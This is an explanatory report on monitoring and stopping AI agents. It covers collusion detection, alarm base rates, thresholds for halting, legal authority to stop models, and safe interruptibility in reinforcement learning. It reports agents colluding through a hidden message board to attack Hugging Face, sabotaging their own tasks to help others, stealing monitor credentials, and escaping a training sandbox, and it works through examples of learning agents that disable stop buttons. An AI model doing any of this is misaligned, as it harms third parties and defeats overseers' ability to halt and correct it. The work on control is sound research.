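Some dangers come from how agents behave together rather than from any one agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a marketplace where each seller uses an agent to set prices. After many adjustments, every agent independently works out that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises. Prices climb without any agreement between the agents. Someone reading the agents' reasoning might notice this logic. If not, the marketplace's operator can still see prices rising together and suspend the agents involved.

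*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes separate overseer agents that have no stake in the outcome. They would watch results, such as prices and resource use, for suspiciously stable patterns, and check messages, tool calls and shared memory for signs of hidden signalling.

An overseer like this would have had plenty of evidence in July. One oddly named directory in a software store means little, but thousands of them from agents that are supposed to be working alone indicate a network. METR also describes agents that deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. In such an agent's own log, this would look like an ordinary crash or a bad decision. The purpose becomes clear only when the overseer connects it to another agent's request. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine whose assignments at some point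 traced back to a single coordinator, PHASEONE[big].

Counting messages isn't always enough. In the training run where OpenAI found a sharp rise in serious unauthorised communication, the overall rate stayed fairly constant, so a monitor that tracked only the total would have missed the rise.

Detection across agents usually needs many events before a pattern stands out, so it may be the last detector to respond to a danger that starts with one agent. It also needs records from every agent. In a marketplace those records belong to competing companies, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that the marketplace's rules require them to share monitoring data. Even with full records, similar behaviour doesn't prove coordination. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they reason alike and may do the same thing at the same time.

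### Hard cases for dangerous cognition

The term "dangerous cognition" clearly covers an agent planning to steal passwords, but it is much harder to apply to an agent that thinks about an attack in order to refuse it. In July, one agent that found the message board wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." It did not take part. A second agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," but later went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

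The two agents were almost indistinguishable when they wrote those lines. A monitor that searched for talk of hacking would have flagged both, and one that accepted a stated objection as reassurance would have cleared both. They differed in what they did next. An agent that has considered an attack and rejected it should probably be watched more closely for a while, particularly if other agents can still send it messages, but there is no reason to halt it.

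A security researcher's agent is hard to monitor for a different reason, because planning and carrying out an attack may be its assigned work. ExploitGym tested agents on work of this kind. Hugging Face then met the same problem as a defender. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", as Newstex's *From simulation to reality* quotes the company. Legitimate and malicious work may involve identical reasoning. The difference lies in who authorised the work and against which target, which the monitor can't determine from the agent's reasoning alone. It also needs a copy of the assignment from a source the agent cannot edit.

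The hardest case may be agents whose steps are harmless individually but harmful in combination. Suppose the company moving its files gives the job to two agents. One copies the payroll to a temporary folder as a sensible backup. The other makes that folder public so that clients can collect their documents, which would be fine if the payroll were not in it. The payroll is now on the internet, but even a perfect reader of the agents' reasoning would find nothing dangerous to report.

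A common definition of collusion requires a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the colluders at someone else's expense. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit this definition well, since no agent lost by the attack and it isn't obvious that any gained. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) instead looks for actions that harm other agents or outsiders, and the platform's operator decides what counts as harm. This seems the better approach for a network of agents because it doesn't require proof of intent. The monitor still has to find the harmful combination, which in the payroll example means tracking what is in each folder and who can open it.

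### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. In an invented example, a company runs 10,000 agents, and 1 in 1,000 runs is dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Type of run | Number | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | about 100 | about 9,890 |

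The monitor raises about 109 alarms, of which 9 (roughly 8%) are real. Responders will often find that the first ten alarms they check are all false, and may start checking later ones less carefully.

If a second monitor with the same error rates examined only the flagged runs, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 8 real alarms and 1 false one would remain, but one more dangerous run would be missed. The mistakes are likely to be related, though, since two language models will tend to find the same security researcher suspicious. Pairing monitors that use different evidence, such as a chain-of-thought monitor and a tripwire, should work better than running two of the same kind.

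The calculation also assumes that dangerous runs are scattered at random. In a network they cluster, because agents can draw others in, as they did on the message board. If 5% of the 10,000 runs were dangerous, the same monitor would raise 450 real alarms and 95 false ones, so more than four in five alarms would be real. One confirmed case should therefore make responders take the next alarm from the same system much more seriously. On July 5, the responders already had a confirmed case from June 27 in the same store.

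Real monitors can have a far lower false-alarm rate than the one in the example. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced at least 100,000 alerts, so the actual rate for moderate-severity alerts must have been far lower.

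The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but it may have missed cases that employees didn't notice either. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same gap, and METR acknowledges that the companies may have missed much more severe incidents. A developer can better estimate how much its monitor misses by planting dangerous runs and counting how many the monitor flags, as long as the planted runs resemble real ones.

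### Whether thought alone can justify a stop

There is a good argument for stopping an agent before it acts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread through its systems within hours, and a monitor that lags behind the agent may report an action only after it is complete. If an agent holds a stolen password and has written a plan to use it on a system outside its assignment, that is probably the clearest warning anyone will get.

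But considering an act is part of deciding against it. A rule that halted every agent that thought about an attack would have stopped the agents that refused, along with most legitimate security work. A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what it will do. With figures like those in the example, more than 90% of the halted agents would have been harmless.

How much evidence is needed to stop an agent depends on the kind of stop. A harness can hold one tool call for review, or pause the agent, and reverse either decision a few minutes later. The agent's reasoning alone seems enough to justify these stops, provided it contains a specific plan and the agent has the means to carry it out. Even a short pause can cause problems if people depend on the agent's work, but usually it will not. Permanently ending the run or withdrawing a model ought to require more evidence, such as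 a first step towards the harm, contact with a tripwire, or the same plan appearing in several agents. OpenAI's guide for developers similarly treats its flags as a reason to review what the agent did, not as proof that it disobeyed.

A probe's score is a weaker basis for stopping an agent than a written plan, because a reviewer can compare a plan with the assignment and see whether the monitor misunderstood. A reviewer can't check a score this way, so when one exceeds the threshold, it is sensible to hold the agent's next action and look for other evidence.

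## Who decides what counts as dangerous

On June 27, OpenAI's responders worked out roughly what the agents were doing and let the evaluation run anyway. They seem to have had no agreed rule for when such evidence requires stopping an evaluation. Such a rule has to specify which harm to prevent, how much evidence of it is enough, and who may act on it. People can agree on one of these and disagree on the others. For example, a company and a government might both accept that a model could help a hacker but disagree about whether the risk justifies withdrawing the model and who should decide.

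### Which harms count

Governments already disagree about what is worth stopping, and Perez surveys their laws. In South Korea, the head of a central government agency can call for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Chinese rules from 2023 require a company whose AI service produces illegal content to stop generating it, and regulators can suspend the service if the company refuses. California requires AI providers to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered a system so that it can't disclose where its output came from. An agent that publishes an illegal political essay could be stopped under the Chinese rules but not under the Korean shutdown power.

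Some triggers for a halt depend on a model's capabilities, and others on its conduct. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, commits it to halt development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability until the company has specified suitable safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company applied this policy in August to Astra, which had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. It was the first time OpenAI had paused AI development over safety concerns. A capability trigger can take effect before anything goes wrong, but it may hold back a model that would never have caused harm. A conduct trigger avoids that problem but will usually take effect later.

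### How much evidence is enough

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm, and *p* is the probability that the danger is real. Stopping a harmless agent costs *C*, mostly in lost work. Stopping a dangerous one averts a loss of *L*, after subtracting any disruption the stop causes. The expected cost of stopping is then (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected saving is *pL*. Stopping pays when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

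which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a justified stop prevents as much loss as a needless stop causes, stopping is worthwhile only when the alarm is more likely right than wrong. If it prevents 99 times as much, stopping is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is right is just above 1%.

In the earlier invented example, only 9 of the monitor's roughly 109 alarms, about 8%, were real. Halting all 109 agents would avert a loss of 9*L* but cause a loss of 100*C*, which is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 11 times *C*. An alarm that is usually wrong can therefore justify stopping an agent, provided the stop does little harm and the danger is serious.

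The threshold for stopping an agent rises when stopping is itself harmful. Suppose cutting off an agent that schedules hospital appointments does harm *H* whether or not the alarm is right. A needless stop then costs *C* + *H*, and a justified one saves only *L* − *H*, so the threshold becomes (*C* + *H*) / (*C* + *L*). The table shows the effect for an invented case in which the danger would cost $50,000.

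| Type of stop | Cost if needless | Loss averted if justified | Stop if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | $100 | $50,000 | 0.2% |
| Ending the run | $1,000 | $50,000 | 2% |
| Ending the run, with $10,000 of harm to patients | $11,000 | $40,000 | 22% |
| The same, with a backup that cuts that harm to $1,000 | $2,000 | $49,000 | 4% |

An alarm with an 8% chance of being right justifies every stop in the table except the one that harms patients without a backup. If the harm from stopping were as large as the danger, no amount of evidence would justify that stop, and the hospital would need a safer way to stop the agent.

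The loss averted also depends on timing. The agents had already read OpenAI's stored secrets when its responders began stopping the runs on July 19, so stopping them could no longer prevent that loss. Waiting for better evidence improves the estimate of *p*, but *L* shrinks in the meantime, which is a good reason to pause first and investigate afterwards.

A bigger difficulty is that the person deciding may not bear both costs. Suppose the company in the table would pay the full $1,000 for ending a run needlessly but only $5,000 of the $50,000 loss, and outsiders would bear the rest. It would then stop a run only when the chance of the loss exceeded 1,000/6,000, or about 17%, so it would let the agent continue after an alarm that indicated an 8% chance and should have stopped it. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but would pay nothing for a needless shutdown would tend to stop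 runs too readily. The choice of who decides therefore also affects how much evidence it takes to stop a run.

The formula is least useful for catastrophes. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies stopping, and people are left arguing about probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

### The 30-minute rule

After the July attack, OpenAI shifted the burden of proof to those who would let a flagged activity continue. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, such as those for breaches of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment at once, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, by contrast, doubt seems to have let the evaluation continue.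 OpenAI treated Astra much as it now treats these alerts, acting when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

The rule sets a very low threshold for stopping, which makes sense for internal tests because pausing one loses some computing time and delays a result. If the rule had applied on July 19 and staff had been paged when the alert went off, they would have paused the runs by about 12:35 UTC, two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule would probably have required a pause on June 27 as well, since the alarm was real and the responders knew it.

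Up to an hour could still pass after concerning activity surfaces, even if everyone meets the target, because OpenAI aims to send notifications within 30 minutes and the rule's own 30 minutes start only when staff receive the page. The rule also leaves staff to decide how much counts as "the relevant activity". Pausing one agent in a network while hundreds continue may satisfy the wording without removing the danger.

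An incident on September 20 suggests that a rule about when to stop an agent is of little use without a reliable way to stop it. An OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on a training environment and reached the internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours, and *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

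In August, OpenAI had still not settled who could pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. It promised to clarify these decision rights in its incident plan. It was also building a system to terminate evaluations if the people paged did not respond quickly. Its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

### Taking people out of the decision

The obvious argument for automatic shutdown is speed, because agents can spread through a company's systems overnight. People are also poor monitors. Perez notes that attention fades when someone watches a process that rarely needs intervention, and that overseers tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing approach and go around if it becomes unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, even though they are trained, alert and in personal danger.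 A tired engineer who has to stop an expensive test to protect strangers may not do better.

But an automatic system repeats its mistakes at machine speed. It may halt a security researcher's agent every time the agent does its assigned work. It also gives attackers a new target, since anyone who can set off the alarm can shut down the service. Agents that steal a monitoring tool's credentials, as agents did on July 19, might suppress an automatic shutdown or use it against someone else. A person who stops an agent can also be asked to explain the decision, which matters when the stop has injured someone.

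These objections are much weaker for a pause than for a permanent shutdown, and much weaker for an internal test than for a service people rely on. Automatic pauses for severe alerts in internal testing seem clearly worthwhile, with a person deciding afterwards whether to restart. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all its internal uses of models with tools, so automatic pauses would have wide coverage. For the hospital agent in the table, an automatic cut-off would be reckless unless a backup took over at the same moment.

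### Perez's four dimensions of stopping

Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice, of which a button is only one part. This section illustrates the theory's four dimensions with the July attack and the escalator from Perez's introduction.

| Dimension | What it covers | Escalator | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can be stopped, where, how fast and how safely | The whole machine, at once | Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could end the runs |
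| Interruption authority | Who may stop it, and against whose objection | Anyone present | Each company, over its own systems |
| Epistemic triggers | What evidence justifies a stop | A danger anyone can see | OpenAI had no clear trigger for agents coordinating without permission |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts | Anyone's | A team saw the message board in May, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it |

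The last dimension, whether anyone will listen to the person who has the evidence, is the most original. It is easy to overlook because rules about evidence usually concern how strong it must be. Companies that deploy AI often notice trouble before the developer does, yet Perez finds that this knowledge gives them no say in whether a model keeps running elsewhere. None of the dimensions covers which harms to prevent, although triggers make little sense until someone has decided that.

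Even when all four are in place, a stop can fail. On February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. An AI company that gives every engineer the right to halt a run should also expect to rehearse halting one.

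### What stopped harmful AI in practice

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez set aside 80 to develop the method and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved the models' disagreements under rules fixed before that stage began, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

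Of the remaining 1,213, nothing stopped the system in 972, or about 80%. The 241 stops came from several sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The built-in kill switch was thus the least common way for a harmful system to stop. Perez judged all 972 failures avoidable. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 cases lacked the necessary legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the necessary technology.

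The pattern reverses for agents. Among systems acting over several steps with little supervision, the missing piece was legal in only 5 cases and technical in 30. More autonomous systems were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for the least autonomous. But of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, so the study, though good evidence about AI in general, provides little evidence about the kind of agent that attacked Hugging Face.

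The 80% figure should also be treated with caution because a database of harms will miss many dangers that someone stopped quietly in time, and so understates how often stops succeed. It can also be hard to distinguish a stop from a late reaction. Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian counts as a stop, but a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots days after one hit a child does not.

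The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on feasibility in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and found that 5 needed correcting. The large share of legal gaps also depends partly on the study's choice to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, even though reliable screening isn't technically feasible. Classifying those cases as technical would reduce the legal share. The finding that most harmful systems in the database kept running is much more reliable, since it also holds among the incidents on which both models agreed.

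### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest recent test of who should have the authority to stop an AI system came in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use. Unlike Mythos, it had classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

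The government cited a demonstrated bypass of Fable's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

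Anthropic was disputing two parts of the threshold, the probability of danger and the loss averted. Withdrawing Fable would avert very little if an attacker could get the same help from another model. The withdrawal was also certain to harm many users, including some of the defenders for whom Anthropic had built the Mythos programme. The government may have had evidence that outweighed these objections, but it disclosed none, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified.

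The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. After the government validated the fix, Fable returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. This sequence was sensible, but no statute required it. A different government could have lifted the order without checking the fix, or unreasonably left it in place.

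### Who is best placed to order a stop

The operator, the company or person using an agent, usually sees trouble first and can act without asking anyone. Operators are therefore well placed to halt a single run, but they can do almost nothing about a danger in the model itself. In June, for example, a business worried about Fable could have stopped only its own use of it.

The developer knows the most about the model and, if it controls the weights, can withdraw it everywhere, as Anthropic did within hours. It also loses the most from stopping. Anthropic thought the June withdrawal unnecessary, and OpenAI let its evaluation run on June 27. Either company may have judged honestly, but outsiders have little reason to rely on a company's assessment of its own product. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with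 the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. It should improve the evidence, but the arrangement is voluntary and doesn't let the evaluators stop anything.

An infrastructure provider, such as a cloud company, can cut off the computers an agent runs on, even when the agent's operator won't cooperate or can't be found. But the provider knows very little about what the agent is doing, and cutting off those computers may also take innocent customers offline. The provider seems best suited to carrying out someone else's order in an emergency.

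Courts suit disputes over long bans because they hear both sides and can bind a company that disagrees. But someone has to bring a case, and the court needs time to hear it. A dispute over whether LinkedIn could block a company from copying its public pages lasted more than five years. Even an urgent injunction requires a claimant who knows about the danger, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents were attacking it.

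A government can order a stop on behalf of people who have never heard of the agent, and one did so in June, within three days of Fable's release. But governments depend heavily on the developer for evidence and tend to use whatever law is available. The June order was an export control, so it distinguished between users by nationality, which has little to do with who is likely to misuse a model. This distinction also turned a restriction on some users into a shutdown for all.

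None of these candidates is adequate alone. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly find that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. The most defensible division of authority lets whoever is closest to the danger order a short pause, and requires more evidence and outside review the longer a stop lasts or the more people it affects.

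### Stop provisions in law

Few laws divide the power in this way. Perez examined 40 instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop. These are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, and two instruments each from China and South Korea. Only three provide for stopping a system while it operates. The survey leaves out laws on particular activities, such as driving, so it understates governments' powers. In 2021, for example, California's motor vehicle regulator suspended a company's permit to test driverless cars.

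Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known provision, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe state. Under Article 26, an organisation using such a system must suspend it when the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority can press the button, and the Act does not specify what evidence should lead the overseer to press it. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, but probably would not have included OpenAI's internal hacking test. The Act is in force, but its original timetable applied most of the high-risk rules only from August 2, 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

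For general-purpose models, Article 93 gives the Commission a power closer to the one the US government used in June. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This can take a model off the market, but it doesn't provide a procedure for halting an agent while it is breaking into a server.

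Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility most fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can require them to do so. But none of the instruments Perez surveyed specifies the order in which to stop an agent's parts or who may approve a return to service.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. An executive order signed a week before the Fable directive did not authorise mandatory approval of new models. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. New York's current version takes effect in January 2027. Neither law gives the officials who receive these reports the power to interrupt the model.

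The AI Kill Switch Act would fill part of the gap. It would require developers above set levels of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined incident, and the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, but would have to obey in the meantime. Because the power requires an incident, it probably wouldn't have covered the June withdrawal, when no one had shown any harm. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it.

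*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two further House bills from September. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) covers three broader proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to throttle, suspend or shut down a model after an incident | Introduced July 23, sent to a House subcommittee, not law as of October |
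| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards for controlling agents | Introduced September 15 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A kill switch, to keep people in control of complex AI systems | Introduced September 24 |
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator that can block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal, not law as of December 4 |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Proposal, not law as of December 4 |
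| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft as of December 4 |

Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The three broader proposals mainly concern which models may be developed or released. The Kill Switch Act deals more directly with systems already running, but its orders would go to the developer, not the cloud companies whose servers an agent may be using.

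### Abuse of the power to stop

Whoever can halt AI systems has power over everyone who depends on them. A government could use that power to punish a company that criticised it or to silence a service that carried unwelcome opinions, and could cite secret evidence as its reason. The Chinese rules already tie the suspension of AI services to illegal content, which in practice means whatever the state has made illegal. Foreign users have particular reason to worry, because the June order cut them off from an American product by name. McEachran warns that a kill switch could disrupt daily operations around the world. Companies might also misuse the power, for instance by reporting a rival's model as dangerous, and criminals could forge stop requests.

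Perez proposes putting limits in the law that creates the power. An emergency order should name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, spare other users as far as possible, and expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary. It should also state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. Those affected should get a prompt review. The June order fell short on several of these points. Expiry probably matters most, because it makes the government come back with evidence, whereas an open-ended order leaves the company to prove its model is safe.

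Review protects less than it appears to if the reviewers can't see the evidence or have no one who can assess it. It can also come too late. The Kill Switch Act allows 60 days to take a case to a federal appeals court, but the whole Fable shutdown lasted 19 days. A judge could still rule afterwards that such an order had been unlawful, which might deter the next one, but the ruling could not make up for the weeks of access users had lost.

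The US government stopped two models in June without a law written for the purpose, and therefore without the limits such a law could impose. Anyone who would prefer that the government had no power to stop models therefore can't rely on the absence of a statute to prevent it. A statute might still make stops more frequent by making them easier and more respectable. That drawback would be worth accepting if the statute also barred the government from stopping models by improvised means, but none of the bills is certain to do that.

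Keeping the power to halt agents obscure doesn't solve the problem either. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London lets anyone stop an escalator in an emergency and fines people who do it without good reason. A similar system for AI agents would let many people order a short pause, record who ordered it and why, and penalise those who abuse the right. This works only if pauses cause little disruption, so hospitals, banks and utilities would need a way to keep essential services going without the agent. Perez would make this a legal duty. Having such a backup would also make it harder for a government to threaten these institutions by switching an agent off.

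## Interrupting a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruption

Stopping an agent during training can change how it behaves later. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and a halted agent usually earns none. If operators halt an agent often enough, it may learn to avoid the places where this happens or to disable the stop button.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it in to keep it dry. These interruptions reduce the average reward for working outside to at most 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which the person did not intend.

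### Building the interruption into the agent

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its environment. An agent acts according to a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Their interruption scheme has three parts.

| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation function, *I* | When an interruption starts | The operator sends a signal, or the robot nears a cliff edge |
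| Probability, *θ* | How often the agent obeys | 90% early in training, rising towards 100% |
| Interruption policy, *σ* | What the agent does while interrupted | It backs away from the edge |

If *π* is the agent's ordinary policy, the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s* becomes

*θI*(*s*) *σ*(*a*|*s*) + (1 − *θI*(*s*)) *π*(*a*|*s*).

*I* and *θ* are part of the agent because they describe what it does once somebody has pressed the button, not how often somebody presses it.

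A policy is safely interruptible if, for every possible *I* and *σ*, there is some schedule of *θ* rising to 1 under which the agent still learns to do its original task optimally. The test compares two quantities at each step of an interrupted history. *V** is the future reward that an optimal policy would collect from that point if the interruptions ceased, and *V* is the reward that the learned policy would collect from the same point. The strong version of the definition requires the gap *V** − *V* to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time does.

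A safely interruptible agent thus ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. This assumption is false for a robot that someone stops every day, but it gives the robot no reason to resist being stopped.

An agent can easily meet the definition if its training ends before anyone uses the button. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes an agent trained this way. When a person then interrupted it 50 times, its reward fell from 9,967 to 5,655, yet it never disabled the button, because nothing in its training had linked the button to lost reward. The definition is harder to meet when an agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

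### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. Suppose the action earns reward *r* and leads to state *s*′. Q-learning then updates the entry like this:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

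Here *α* is the learning rate, *γ* is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum is over all the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. Sarsa drops the maximum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′)]

In Sarsa, *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

To see what this does, suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for every minute it travels. On the short route, it takes one minute to reach a corridor and another to pass through it. The long route avoids the corridor and takes four minutes. People work in the corridor, so on half the trips an operator makes the robot park there, which ends the trip with no further reward or cost. The robot can also spend an extra minute flipping a switch that blocks the stop signal. Later rewards count in full (*γ* = 1).

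From the corridor, going on is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and parking is worth 0. The three plans then have these values:

| Learning rule | Short route | Long route | Block the signal, then short route | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −1 + 9 = 8 | 6 | 7 | Take the short route and park when told |
| Sarsa | −1 + (½ × 9 + ½ × 0) = 3.5 | 6 | 7 | Block the signal |

Without the switch, the Sarsa robot would take the long route whenever the operator stopped it on more than two trips in nine, or about 22%.

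A single update shows where the difference comes from. Suppose both robots currently value the short route at 8, the learning rate is 0.1, and the operator stops them in the corridor. Sarsa's new value is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0) = 7.1. Q-learning's value stays at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−1 + 9) = 8, because its update uses the value of the best action in the corridor, whether or not the robot took it.

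Orseau and Armstrong's proof generalises this. Interruptions affect which entries Q-learning updates and how often, but as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the table still converges to the values it would have reached without interruptions. Sarsa's table instead converges to the values of the interrupted behaviour.

Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change to the update. The agent draws *a*′ from its ordinary policy instead of using the action that the interruption forced. The delivery robot's ordinary policy would have continued through the corridor, so the short route keeps its value of 8.

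All this depends on the software recording the action the robot actually took. If it logs "go on" when the robot parked, the value of going on falls to 4.5, the value of the short route falls to 3.5, and Q-learning avoids interruption just as Sarsa does. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in a test much like the delivery example. Their agent crossed a small grid through a cell that stopped it half the time, and a button on a longer path disabled the stop. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, left the button alone only after they changed the code to learn from the action executed instead of the one the agent had proposed.

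### What the proof needs

If the operator stopped the delivery robot on every trip and the robot always obeyed, it would never get through the corridor or learn that doing so is worth 9. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions early on. They also assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The learning rates for each entry must sum to infinity so that learning never stalls, and their squares must have a finite sum so that the noise dies away.

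The agent must explore as well, by choosing an action at random with a probability *ε* that falls to zero. One schedule that works depends on *n*, the number of times the agent has visited the current state:

*ε* = *c*/√*n* and *θ* = 1 − *c*′/√*n*,

where *c* and *c*′ are constants between 0 and 1. On the *n*th visit, the chance that the agent both ignores a stop and picks a particular one of its *m* actions at random is at least

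(1/*m*) × (*c*/√*n*) × (*c*′/√*n*) = *cc*′/(*mn*).

The sum of 1/*n* over all visits grows without limit, which guarantees that the agent tries every action infinitely often. If *ε* and 1 − *θ* each shrank like 1/*n*, their product would shrink like 1/*n*², its sum over all visits would be finite, and the agent might stop trying an action too early.

With *c*′ = 1, this agent may ignore one stop in ten on its hundredth visit to a state and one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. Those rates are acceptable in a simulator but alarming near a real cliff. The schedule covers the worst case, in which someone tries to stop the agent every time. The delivery robot gets through the corridor on half its trips, so it could obey every stop from the first day and still learn. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether *θ* could rise faster in general.

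### Learning from another agent's interruptions

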